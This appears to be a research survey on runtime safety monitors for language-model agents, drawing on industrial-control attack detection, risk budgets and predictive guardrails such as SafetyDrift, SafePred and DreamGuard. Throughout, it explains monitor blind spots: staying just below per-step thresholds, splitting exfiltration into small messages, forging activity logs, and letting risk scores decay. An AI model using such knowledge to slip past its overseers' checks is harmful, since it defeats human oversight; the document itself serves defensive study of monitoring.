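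Current monitors for language-model agents can record much more than one flag. Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), stores the inputs and outputs of every tool call and relevant facts about the tools' state. A developer writes rules about the sequence of calls, for instance that the agent must confirm a customer's identity before opening an order. When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the record and uses a logic solver to check whether the extended record satisfies the rules. If it doesn't, the language model has to generate a different call.

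In one test, a customer wanted to return a camera. An agent under DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a language model to judge compliance, opened the order and disclosed its details without first confirming the customer's identity. Agent-C's rule requires an earlier identity check that succeeded and matched the order's owner, so a check on another customer doesn't count.

In tests on retail and airline customer service, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both models from 2025. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Compliance is perfect by design because no call runs until it passes the check, but the check covers only rules that somebody has written down.

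Pandey and colleagues also tested an agent whose disclosures were each permitted but could together reveal more than the user had consented to. They did so in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that considered the actions together eliminated the problem.

### What a monitor with memory can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out the limits of monitors that watch a run step by step and halt it before it breaks a rule. He describes them as *security automata*, each with a set of internal states and the steps that each state allows. In his first example, a program may not send messages after reading a file. The automaton enforces this rule with a stored flag that needs only two states, however long the run is. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the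 program reads a file. The second state allows every step except sending, so an attempt to send ends the run.

Schneider proves that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. Whether a run breaks such a rule must depend on that run alone. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can make it acceptable, and every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

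A requirement that something good eventually happens fails the third condition. Suppose a seller must deliver after a customer pays. The monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver, but it can't prevent the seller from doing nothing. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, but the monitor can enforce the deadline only if it is measured in steps. A deadline measured in seconds can still pass after the monitor halts the program.

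Language-model agents have the same problem. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a gate that can refuse a booking and let the run continue. The gate prevents wrong actions but can't force the right one, and the remaining failures are omissions. A monitor that can insert its own actions, such as one with a backup controller, can enforce some rules outside Schneider's class.

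Restrictions on information flow fail the first condition, because whether an action reveals a secret depends on what the program would have done if the secret had been different. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but must not reveal why the user is busy. Suppose the same slots are free in both cases, but the assistant offers Tuesday when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting and Thursday when it is a confidential job interview. Each offer is acceptable by itself, and the leak can be seen only by comparing the two runs.

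They prove from this that a monitor which checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind. Any single run could have come from an assistant that would have made the same offer whatever the reason, so flagging it risks a false alarm. Remembering more of that run doesn't help. Nine language models approved nearly all the actions when they judged them one at a time, but flagged the problem when they could compare the two runs. None of the six guardrails the paper surveys makes such a comparison.

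A designer can avoid the problem by blocking every disclosure after the assistant has read the private reasons, but this also blocks many harmless offers. The monitor could instead rerun the assistant with a different reason in the calendar and compare the results. But language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so two offers may differ by chance. The monitor would need many runs, and even then its evidence would be statistical. Schneider's class excludes monitors with information about future steps or alternative runs. He notes that such information makes a monitor more powerful, but leaves open by how much.

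### Choosing which facts to keep

Schneider notes that some safety properties need memory that grows without limit, such as a rule that compares a value with the sum of all earlier ones, but that the security rules people use in practice need little. Storage is therefore rarely the obstacle, and deciding in advance which events should change the monitor's record is harder. A rule against sending messages after a file read works only if the designer has identified every way to do either, and an agent that can run arbitrary commands has many ways to do both. The agent must also be unable to alter the record.

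The fact a rule depends on may not appear in the run at all. One shop in Kamath and colleagues' tests allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The agent's earlier calls don't necessarily show how the customer paid, so Agent-C looks it up in the shop's records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats reliable records of where data came from as a prerequisite for enforcing rules that depend on history.

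*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) shows how incomplete records affect a monitor called Sentinel. Across 599 runs, Sentinel raised only five false alarms but missed 37 violations that human reviewers had confirmed. It has difficulty when an agent reads many documents with different restrictions, because it must determine who may receive text that draws on all of them, and its flat list of sources is too simple for long sessions. It also has difficulty when the user types confidential information straight into the conversation. Sentinel sets a flag only when the agent reads a file, so in this case the flag stays at 0.

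## Small deviations that add up below the alarm threshold

A monitor can look far enough ahead, keep a record of every step, and still miss harm that builds up in small amounts. Suppose a company lets its office agent send up to 20 customer records in one message without approval. The agent could send 3,000 records out of the company, 15 in each of 200 messages, without triggering the check, because the threshold applies to each message separately.

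Lowering the threshold to zero isn't practical, because normal work also involves sending some records and the monitor would constantly raise false alarms. Any usable per-step threshold therefore allows small deviations without an alarm, and a policy can make one at every step.

### Two alarm rules

Engineers who protect water plants and power grids have studied this problem closely, since physical damage often builds up gradually. Their monitors use a model of the plant to predict each sensor reading, then calculate the *residual*, r, which is the difference between the predicted and reported readings. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways of turning residuals into alarms.

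A *stateless test* judges each step alone and raises an alarm if the size of the residual, |r(k)|, exceeds a threshold. A *stateful test* carries a record of earlier steps forward. The one they use is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which starts at S(0) = 0 and follows the rule

$$S(k+1)=\max\bigl(0,\;S(k)+|r(k)|-\delta\bigr)$$

When S passes its own threshold, the test raises an alarm and resets S to zero. The constant δ allows for noise. The designer sets it above the average residual in normal operation, so that S tends to fall back towards zero when nothing is wrong. Because S can't go below zero, a long quiet period doesn't offset later deviations.

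Suppose the stateless test has a threshold of 1, and the cumulative test has δ = 0.2 and a threshold of 2. A steady deviation of 0.25 never triggers the stateless test. In the cumulative test, it adds 0.05 to S at each step, so S reaches 2 after 40 steps and exceeds the threshold at step 41.

| Deviation per step | Stateless test | Cumulative test | Total deviation at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
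| 0.20 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm, so no limit |
| 0.25 | No alarm | Step 41 | 10.25 |
| 0.30 | No alarm | Step 21 | 6.3 |
| 0.50 | No alarm | Step 7 | 3.5 |
| 1.00 | No alarm | Step 3 | 3.0 |

A deviation of 0.2 or less never raises an alarm, however long it lasts. More generally, S is always at least as large as the sum of all the residuals minus δ for each step. If the test has stayed silent for n steps with a threshold of τ, then

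$$\sum_{k}|r(k)|\le n\delta+\tau$$

In the example, the cumulative test can miss up to 202 units of deviation over 1,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for the stateless test. The cumulative test limits undetected drift to about δ per step, but the total still grows with time. To limit the total, the designer needs to cap it directly, such as at 500 customer records per run, or cap the state itself, such as the water level in a tank.

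Making the allowance δ very small doesn't solve the problem. If δ is below the normal average, S climbs even when nothing is wrong and eventually causes a false alarm, whatever the threshold (Murguia and Ruths, 2017, *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*).

The effect of steady drift depends on the system. If a system corrects a tenth of its accumulated error at each step, a deviation of 0.2 per step never pushes the error past 2, so limiting the deviation per step also limits the total error. Without any correction, the error keeps growing as long as the drift continues. Leaked records accumulate this way because the agent can't take them back.

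For stable systems, Murguia and Ruths calculate how much error each test can leave undetected when both have the same false alarm rate. With two sensors and false alarms on 1% of steps, their formula gives a limit on undetected error about 2.1 times as high for the single-step test as for the cumulative one. At 10% false alarms, the ratio is about 1.5. In their simulation of a chemical reactor, which used a larger δ, the ratio was only 1.28.

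### Testing against an opponent who adapts

Urbina and colleagues tried both tests on a room-sized experimental water-treatment plant. One stage controls acidity: a pump adds hydrochloric acid when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 would damage the plant's membranes and pipes. The researchers set each test's threshold to give a false-alarm probability of 0.01, then introduced faults. Both tests raised an alarm when the pH sensor reported falsely high values, but only the stateful test raised one when the pump kept running when commanded to stop and reported that it had stopped.

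The stateful test also detected 100% of the random attacks the researchers tried, but those attacks took no account of the detector. The researchers therefore considered an opponent who knows the plant model, the test and the threshold, and always stays below the alarm level. If the designer lowers the threshold, this opponent makes smaller changes. Every detector has a detection rate of zero against this opponent by definition, so the rate can't show which detector is better.

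They propose a different measure, which plots the largest deviation an undetected attack can cause per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms. This suits an adaptive opponent because a tighter test forces the opponent to do less damage, even if the test never catches anyone. A detection rate measured on fixed attacks misses this effect, since those attacks stay the same when the threshold changes. The researchers use the time between false alarms instead of a false-alarm rate because a cumulative test doesn't reach decisions at regular intervals. Operators may also find "one false alarm an hour" easier to judge than a probability.

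The new measure changed the assessment of the pH monitor. With a linear model of the plant, the kind that had done well against fixed attacks, an undetected attack could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes. With the best nonlinear model, it took more than five minutes. No model prevented this given enough time, as expected from a test that limits only the rate of change.

Another stage of the plant has a tank that overflows at 1.1 metres. The controller closes the inlet when the sensor reports 0.8 metres, so water spills if the real level is more than 0.3 metres above the reported one. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. The stateless test could prevent a spill only with thresholds so low that they caused many false alarms. The stateful test could prevent a spill while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

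The stateful test also did better on data from a large US water facility with more than 100 controllers, and in simulations of a power grid. In the simulations, the stateless test did better only at thresholds so low that a false alarm occurred about every 2.4 seconds. Data from a working facility give the most realistic false alarms, but researchers can't attack the facility to measure the damage. Simulations allow any attack but give less realistic false alarms, and the experimental plant falls in between.

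The simulations also showed that a better forecast leaves less room for drift. A model that used the controller's commands as well as past readings allowed about a tenth as much undetected deviation as one that used past readings alone. A controller that responds to accumulated error eventually removed the deviation caused by a compromised actuator, but it gave no such protection against false sensor readings. Even with a compromised actuator, the temporary deviation could still be large. In a power grid, a sudden frequency change of more than 0.5 hertz can damage generators beyond repair.

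The same trade-off appears in later work. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) estimates the size of the set of states an undetected attack can reach at each false-alarm rate. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) suggests switching thresholds at random to ease the trade-off.

These comparisons assume that operators respond to every alarm. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) also covers attacks that raise alarms exactly as often as ordinary noise does. An operator who expects that many false alarms has no reason to investigate, so the deviation can grow arbitrarily large unless another check limits it.

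A residual test also works only if the harm leaves some trace. Urbina and colleagues point out that an opponent who controls all the sensors and actuators can make every reading match the prediction. The residual is then zero apart from noise, so adding it up reveals nothing. An agent that can write its own activity log can evade the test in the same way.

A monitor that tracks the state can sometimes show danger that a residual test misses. In simulations of a chemical plant, *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) tested three attacks in which false readings grew slowly. The anomaly detector raised an alarm almost at the moment of an overflow in one attack and gave no warning before the damage in the other two. A separate measure of the possible impact on the plant showed the danger, and in the excess-pressure attack it rose over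 the few hours before the damage.

### Risk scores that fade

The same method works on conversations with language models, where an attacker may spread a harmful request over many turns. *SafeDream* (2026) notes that the risk score of any single turn is weak and noisy. It converts each score to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the turn is harmful and the chance that it isn't. It then subtracts the average for harmless conversations and keeps a cumulative sum of the excess.

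Suppose harmless turns have average log-odds of −2.2, or a risk of about 10%, and the alarm level is 5. A turn with a risk of 30% has log-odds of −0.85, so it adds 1.35 to the sum. Four such turns in a row raise the alarm, although a cut-off of 50% on each turn would allow all four. *SafeDream* cites a proof that this method gives the shortest detection delay for a given false-alarm rate. But such tests are ideal only for a known type of change, and Murguia and Ruths note that an attacker can produce any pattern of readings they like.

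A cumulative sum also shrinks when deviations stop, which erases the record of earlier ones. In the earlier example, ten steps without any deviation bring S from 2 back to zero. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies the same weakness in agents that work on one goal over many rounds. If the risk score shrinks by a fixed proportion each round, it falls below the limit after a fixed number of rounds, however long the task is. For example, a score of 0.9 that keeps 80% of its value each round is below 0.5 after three rounds.

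LoopHarness lets the score fade until the agent's work breaks a rule that a program can check without judgement, for example when a new task is given more trust than its source justifies. After that, the score never falls. In tests, attacks that exploited information carried over between rounds succeeded 88.4% to 97.6% of the time against other defences and 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness. Without an attack, the agents still completed 96.9% of the target tasks.

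This kind of permanent memory can easily become too strict. An authorised deletion, for example, is a high-impact action but not evidence of an attack. If it permanently raised the score, the monitor would restrict harmless work for the rest of the task. Wu and colleagues therefore count only evidence of an attack towards the score, and handle high-impact actions and uncertain reviews within the current round.

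### Small probabilities and risk budgets

A limit on the probability of harm at each step has the same gap, because risk accumulates over a run. With a 1% chance of a violation at each of 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one is about 63%. By the same calculation, Wu and colleagues find that a defence that works 95% of the time is more likely than not to fail at least once in 14 rounds, if failures are independent.

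A *risk budget* limits the total risk over the whole run to a chosen value ε. The designer gives each step t an allowance ε(t), and the allowances add up to no more than ε. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the total risk stays within ε even if the steps aren't independent. With a budget of 5% for 100 steps, an equal split allows 0.05% per step.

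If the designer doesn't know how long the run will be, the allowances can shrink over time. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, give the example

$$\varepsilon(t)=\frac{6\,\varepsilon}{\pi^2(t+1)^2},\qquad t=0,1,2,\dots$$

which adds up to exactly ε over an endless run. With ε at 5%, the first step gets an allowance of about 3%, the tenth gets 0.03%, and the hundredth gets about three in a million. The budget never quite runs out, but the later steps have almost nothing to spend.

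An equal split also wastes budget, because a step with no risk still uses up its share. The monitor can instead keep a running balance and subtract only the risk the agent takes. But if it subtracts all the risk ahead at every step, it counts the same risk repeatedly. For example, if the agent is walking towards a bridge that carries a 1% risk and is more than five steps away, the monitor uses up a 5% budget before the agent reaches it.

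Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this double counting by charging only for the risk of a violation at the present step, then working out what remains if the agent gets through safely. If the balance is b and the immediate risk is p, the new balance b′ has to satisfy

$$p+(1-p)\,b'=b$$

A step with a 1% risk therefore reduces a 5% balance to about 4.04%.

The balance can also depend on what happens next. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) makes the remaining risk part of the state, and the agent chooses how to divide it among the possible outcomes of its action. Suppose the agent has 5% left, and an action leads to a harmless place nine times in ten and to a dangerous one otherwise. If even the best policy has a 30% risk in the dangerous place, the agent must reserve 30% for that outcome. This uses 3 of its 5 percentage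 points, because the outcome has a one in ten chance. The other 2 points allow a risk of about 2.2% in the harmless place. If the reserve had needed more than 5 points, the shield would not have let the agent choose this action with probability 1.

They prove that the total risk stays within the budget if the monitor has the correct probabilities of the events that affect safety. *ProSh* (2025) uses a similar balance without a known model, but its conditions hold only approximately. The extra choices also make learning harder. Goodall and Belardinelli compared this shield with their simpler one in four environments. Both kept to the safety limit within experimental error, and the simpler one earned more reward in all four.

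*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies a running risk budget to language-model agents. Before each step, the monitor compares an estimate of the risk of unusually bad outcomes with the remaining budget. If the step would exceed the budget, the agent has to propose another action, which goes through the same check. If the step would use up the budget exactly, the monitor allows it and then stops the run.

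### What a budget costs

A long task can run out of permitted risk. If even the safest useful action carries a risk of one in 10,000, a 5% risk budget lasts about 500 steps. After that, the agent has to stop or someone has to approve more risk.

Small allowances are also hard to check. A 10,000-step task with a 5% risk budget allows a risk of one in 200,000 per step, and a monitor that relies on simulation would need about 200,000 simulated futures to produce one failure at that rate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) therefore calculates the uncertainty with formulas. Its shield checks whether a backup controller can bring the system back to a safe region, and its guarantee adds up the allowances for each step.

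One of its tests used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward for up to 1,000 steps. A risk allowance of one in 10,000 per step adds up to 10% over a full run, so the shield guaranteed only a 90% chance of a safe run. The robot stayed safe in practice, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the limits of the backup controller and the small region where it was certain to be safe, so the allowance was not the only cause.

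When several agents spend from the same account, the budget has to limit their combined spending. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, checks on individual orders approved every purchase. The company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents and the same limit, the factor was 48.

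A shared budget kept losses within the limit in every run. Before each purchase, it added a cautious estimate of the money the company couldn't recover to a running total, and refused the purchase if the total would exceed the limit. Splitting a large order into small ones made no difference, because the estimate depended on the orders' value, not their number. With a circuit breaker, which stopped all purchases once observed losses reached the limit, losses exceeded the limit slightly when they were reported immediately and by a factor of 2.2 when they were reported late.

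The shared budget allowed all the routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of the requests in the rush that followed. Its protection depends on deducting the right amount for each action. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's tests, real losses could exceed the limit when the system recorded the wrong type of purchase, or when a common cause made many purchases go bad.

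## How monitors for language-model agents forecast harm

A risk budget works only if the monitor can estimate how much risk each action carries. For a water tank, engineers can calculate this from the physics, but no equations describe what a language-model agent will do after it opens a file. Designers have instead tried counting what agents did next in recorded runs, asking a second language model to predict the consequences in words, or training a small neural network to summarise the run in numbers. Lookahead monitors that rely on such learned forecasts are called *predictive guardrails*.

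### Counting what agents did next

Dhodapkar and Pishori's SafetyDrift monitor describes a run by three facts. *Data exposure* is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, on a five-level scale from none to credentials. *Tool power* is the most powerful kind of tool it has used: reading, writing files, running code or using the network. *Reversibility* is whether the agent's actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all. Twelve rules assign each of the 60 possible combinations to a risk level: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

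Exposure and tool power can only rise during a run, so, as with the credentials flag, the monitor doesn't need a window of past steps. When the office agent reads a sensitive file, the run moves from safe to mild. The run stays at mild when the agent writes a summary that it can later delete, and moves to violated when the agent emails the summary to an outsider.

To forecast the next step, the researchers counted how often agents moved from one level to another in 285 recorded runs. The result is a transition matrix, P:

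| Level now | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

Multiplying the matrix by itself h times gives the probabilities after h steps. Since a run never leaves the violated level, the chance of being there after h steps equals the chance of a violation within h steps:

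$$\Pr(\text{violation within } h \text{ steps from level } i)=\left(P^h\right)_{i,\,\text{violated}}$$

An agent at the mild level, for example, can break a rule immediately (0.13), stay at mild for a step and then break one (0.74 × 0.13), or move to elevated and then break one (0.13 × 0.07). The chance that it breaks a rule within two steps is therefore about 24%. Dhodapkar and Pishori report 46.3% for five steps.

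With no limit on h, the forecast is 100% from every level because the chain has no state for a finished task. The monitor therefore needs a finite horizon, and the main analysis uses five steps.

The combined matrix also makes the mild level look more dangerous than the critical one, which has only a 29.5% chance of leading to a violation within five steps. This is because mild states are common in communication tasks, where every recorded run ended in a violation. The researchers therefore fitted a separate matrix for each of four types of task. They call a level a *point of no return* if its five-step risk is above 85%. In communication tasks, the mild level is just above this threshold, at 85.1%, and the elevated level reaches 96.9%. In data-handling tasks the risk is between 56% and 67% from every level, and in system administration and debugging it is below 5%.

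An agent can still recover from these points of no return. The 85% describes what agents in similar runs usually did next, so a different policy could have a much lower risk from the same state.

When the agent proposes an action, the monitor updates the three facts, looks up the risk for this type of task, and intervenes if that risk exceeds a threshold. Fixed rules classify about 85% of steps, and a small language model classifies the rest. An intervention can block the action, warn the agent or ask a person to approve it.

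The data came from 357 runs in which Claude Sonnet worked on 40 tasks in a simulated environment. The researchers kept 72 runs for testing, of which 38 ended in a violation:

| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model judging one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model shown three recent steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

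SafetyDrift raised the alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. But there were few test runs, so the plausible range is 83% to 99% for the detection rate and 5% to 27% for the false alarm rate.

The type of task may explain most of this result. Of the 186 violations in the full set of 357 runs, 180 came from communication and data-handling tasks. A monitor that ignored the agent's behavior and raised an alarm on every run of these tasks would have detected 96.8% of the violations, with false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs, or 11.7%. These rates are almost the same as SafetyDrift's on the test set. The published figures therefore don't show that SafetyDrift can predict which of two similar runs will end in a violation.

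The labels are also coarse because they depend on which tools the agent used. An email sent after the agent read sensitive data can count as a violation even if the agent removed everything sensitive from the text. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may have inflated the violation rate for communication tasks. It could also make the language-model judges look worse, since a judge that correctly found such an email harmless would be scored as missing a violation.

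ProbGuard, the monitor by Wang and colleagues, also learns a table of transition probabilities, but its designer chooses the yes-or-no facts to suit each rule. A program called PRISM then calculates the chance that the run will never reach an unsafe state. The calculation has no horizon unless the designer sets one. Without one, the result is informative only if the chain has safe states that it never leaves, such as a completed task.

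The monitor has no record of past events except what the designer includes in the state. Wang and colleagues add a countdown to the state for rules with a deadline. For example, one traffic rule requires a car to start moving within 10 seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. The countdown starts when both conditions hold. If it expires before the car moves, the run enters a violation state.

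ProbGuard gave some warning before the violation in all seven driving scenarios. With an alarm threshold of a 30% chance of staying safe, it raised no false alarms. Its warnings came between 15.84 and 0.01 seconds before the violation, and 0.01 seconds is too short to be useful. Raising the threshold to 70% increased the longest warning to 38.66 seconds, but it also caused an alarm on every safe test run.

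The same trade-off appeared in household tasks, where an agent using GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of tasks and completed 59.4%. When ProbGuard stopped the agent whenever its chance of staying safe fell below 90%, the agent behaved unsafely in 2.6% of tasks and completed 10.4%. When ProbGuard warned the agent and let it reconsider, the agent behaved unsafely in 14.1% of tasks and completed 47.7%.

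Wang and colleagues learned each table from only 30 runs. They calculate that they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs of a household task to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimated probabilities are within 0.1 of the true ones. The guarantee assumes that the chosen facts capture everything in the agent's history that affects what it does next.

### Asking a language model what will happen

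A table of counts can't cover harms its designer never thought to describe. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets up a programming project on someone's computer. To get the code running, the agent changes the version of Python that the operating system uses. The project works, but other services that depended on the old version may break, and repairing them could require reinstalling the system.

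SafePred uses a language model as its world model. At each step, the model receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's request, the safety rules, the agent's plan and up to the last seven steps. It predicts in words what will immediately change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, such as whether it will create an obstacle that can't be undone. The model then lists any rules the action would break, and a simple formula turns the list into a risk score.

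If the score is too high, SafePred explains the predicted problem to the agent, which revises its plan and proposes another action. In one test, the agent was about to put a placeholder password into a command that needed administrator rights. The model predicted that the password could end up in logs or shared code. After the warning, the agent stopped and waited for the user to type the password.

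The detailed forecast covers one step. For the longer forecast, Chen and colleagues ask for a general description of the consequences instead of a simulation of each future screen, because they consider long simulations unreliable in an environment that an attacker can change at any time. A prediction about "the rest of the task" therefore has no set length and isn't guaranteed to reach any particular number of steps ahead. The model can take events from before the seven-step window into account only if the screen or the plan still refers to them.

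With SafePred, an agent built on GPT-4o followed the safety rules in 99.0% of tasks on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, up from 87.0%. It also completed 35% of the tasks, up from 22%. On WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. An earlier monitor that judged only the current situation reached 93.0% compliance on OS-Harm and 92.9% on WASP. Compared with no guardrail, SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens (pieces of text that the models process) and roughly tripled the running time.

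Most of the improvement came from risks that Chen and colleagues classify as short-term, including every attack in WASP. They identified 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, and the agent complied with the rules in 93.2% of these without any guardrail. SafePred raised this to 100%, a difference of three tasks. A general safety instruction in the agent's prompt also raised compliance to 100%, but the agent then completed just 2.3% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues note that existing benchmarks contain few examples of delayed or cumulative harm.

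SafePred's main version relies on a large general-purpose model. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a smaller model specifically to forecast and judge. One harm it is meant to predict involves two unrelated jobs on the same computer. An agent sets up graphics software that needs a particular driver, and later plans to install a newer driver to train a machine-learning model. The new driver would break the graphics software, but a monitor can predict this only if it connects the installation to the earlier job.

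The guard model VANGUARD works in two stages. First, it reads the user's request and the run so far and writes a short paragraph about what the agent will probably do next. Then, with this forecast added to its input, it labels the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only the "unsafe" label blocks the action, so the monitor allows actions in runs it labels "potentially unsafe".

To train the model, Xiong and colleagues simulated many runs and split them at important decisions. GPT-5.5 summarised what happened after each split and labelled the first part. This gave 75,180 examples. For each one, the guard model wrote eight forecasts and made eight judgements from each forecast. The reward for a forecast was

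$$r=(1-\lambda)\times\text{accuracy}+\lambda\times\text{usefulness}$$

with λ = 0.5. Accuracy measures how well the forecast agrees with what happened next, and usefulness is the average reward for the judgements based on it. A forecast can be accurate about details that have nothing to do with safety, while one trained only for usefulness has little reason to be true.

The experiments supported rewarding both accuracy and usefulness in training. On three benchmarks, attacks against an agent guarded by VANGUARD succeeded 7.2% of the time on average. The rate rose to 14.5% when training rewarded only accuracy and 12.9% when it rewarded only usefulness, and both versions also blocked much more of the agent's harmless work. When the researchers replaced the forecast with a summary of what actually happened next, attacks succeeded 5.2% of the time, so perfect forecasts would have lowered the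 rate by only about two percentage points.

The average attack success rate across the paper's four benchmarks was 7.1% with VANGUARD, 39.7% without a guard and 23.0% with six other defences. On the benchmark that also measured harmless tasks, the agent completed as many of them with VANGUARD as without it. Each result came from one training run and one evaluation.

The forecast again has no fixed horizon and extends as far as the model's description does. VANGUARD keeps no separate record between steps. It rereads the run at each step, but only up to 6,000 characters, or about a thousand words. A few long documents could fill that space, and the monitor would then miss part of the run.

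Xiong and colleagues also tested how well VANGUARD works with only the beginning of a run. On the three benchmarks used for this test, attacks succeeded 43.2% of the time without a guard. The rate fell to 28.0% when VANGUARD had the first quarter of the run, 17.5% with the first half, and 7.2% with all of it. The monitor can predict some harm early, but most of its protection depends on evidence that appears later.

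Other monitors combine language-model forecasts with different controls. SafeMCP, for example, also limits which tools the agent can use. Zhao and colleagues list SafeMCP, SafePred and JANUS among the methods that motivated their study of whether such forecasts help.

### Summarising the run in numbers

Rereading a growing record with a language model at every step is slow. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a monitor of the same name that keeps a fixed-size summary instead. A language model converts the user's request, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small recurrent network, which carries its internal state from one step to the next, uses these lists to update the summary and predict what it will be after the action. The network learns what to keep, so designers do not have to specify which facts to track, such as data exposure,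 but nobody can easily check whether it has kept a particular fact.

DreamGuard calculates two scores from the predicted summary. The *immediate-hazard score* estimates whether the proposed action would cause harm now, and the *prefix-risk score* estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. The monitor smooths the prefix-risk score over recent steps, so that several weak signs count for more than one, and combines it with the immediate-hazard score. It blocks the action if the immediate-hazard score is high, and pauses the run if the combined score is high.

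The network predicts only one step ahead, but the training labels for the prefix-risk score extend the horizon to three. If a harmful action is k steps away, the target score is

$$y=e^{-(k-1)/1.5},\qquad k=1,2,3$$

The target is therefore 1 at one step before the harmful action, 0.51 at two steps before and 0.26 at three. At earlier steps it is 0, the same as in a run that stays safe, so training penalises the network for predicting harm more than three steps ahead.

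Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift runs and tested it on held-out ones. It detected 96.3% of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe ones. The test set was so small that one run appears to change a rate by 3.7 percentage points. Each check took an average of 25 milliseconds across four benchmarks.

The network's first alarm came on average 3.63 steps before the harmful action. Some alarms must therefore have come more than three steps early, at steps where the training target was zero. This may be because the network detected the type of task, which by itself predicts most violations in this data.

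One of the paper's examples raises further doubts about what the monitor learned. An agent is asked to update a software package that has a known security flaw. DreamGuard allows seven steps in which the agent reads files and runs searches, then pauses the run when the agent requests a page from the public website that distributes Python packages. This request is labeled as the harmful action in the data, although visiting that site is an ordinary part of updating a package. The combined score fell from 0.341 at the second step to 0.007 at the seventh, then jumped to 0.921 at the eighth, even though Lin and colleagues present the case as one of risk building up over time.

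DreamGuard performed worse on data from other sources. With the same alarm thresholds, it detected 76.9% of unsafe runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through planted instructions, but raised false alarms on 29.4% of safe ones. On the security benchmark ASSE-Security, it intervened before the harmful step in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. The hazards in these benchmarks are mostly immediate, which leaves less time for an early warning. Lin and colleagues suggest adjusting the thresholds with data from each new setting.

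SafePred was also tested on the SafetyDrift data, where it detected 37.0% of unsafe runs, raised false alarms on 44.4% of safe ones and took 7.7 seconds per check. Its 99.0% compliance on OS-Harm is compatible with this result because that figure measured how an agent behaved after receiving advice, on tasks where the agent usually complied without it. DreamGuard also had the advantage of training on SafetyDrift runs. Still, the difference between SafePred's two results shows that headline results from separate papers can't be used to rank these monitors.

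In a live test on 100 cases, DreamGuard checked each tool call that a GPT-5.1 agent proposed. The agent handled 72.9% of unsafe cases safely, up from 18.8% without a monitor, and completed 90.4% of harmless tasks, down from 94.2%. With SafePred, it handled 41.7% of unsafe cases safely and completed 67.3% of harmless tasks.

### Agents that respond to the monitor

None of the five papers tested an agent that had learned to get past its monitor. SafetyDrift's results come from recorded runs, which can't change in response to an alarm. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacker may mislead the agent but that the agent itself isn't malicious. DreamGuard's live test used an ordinary agent that hadn't been trained against the monitor.

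JANUS came closest to testing a guard against a model that adapts to it. One of its benchmarks, AgentLAB, uses attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, and VANGUARD reduced their success rate from 28.8% to 8.8%. However, the model that chose the actions did not learn from its encounters with the guard.

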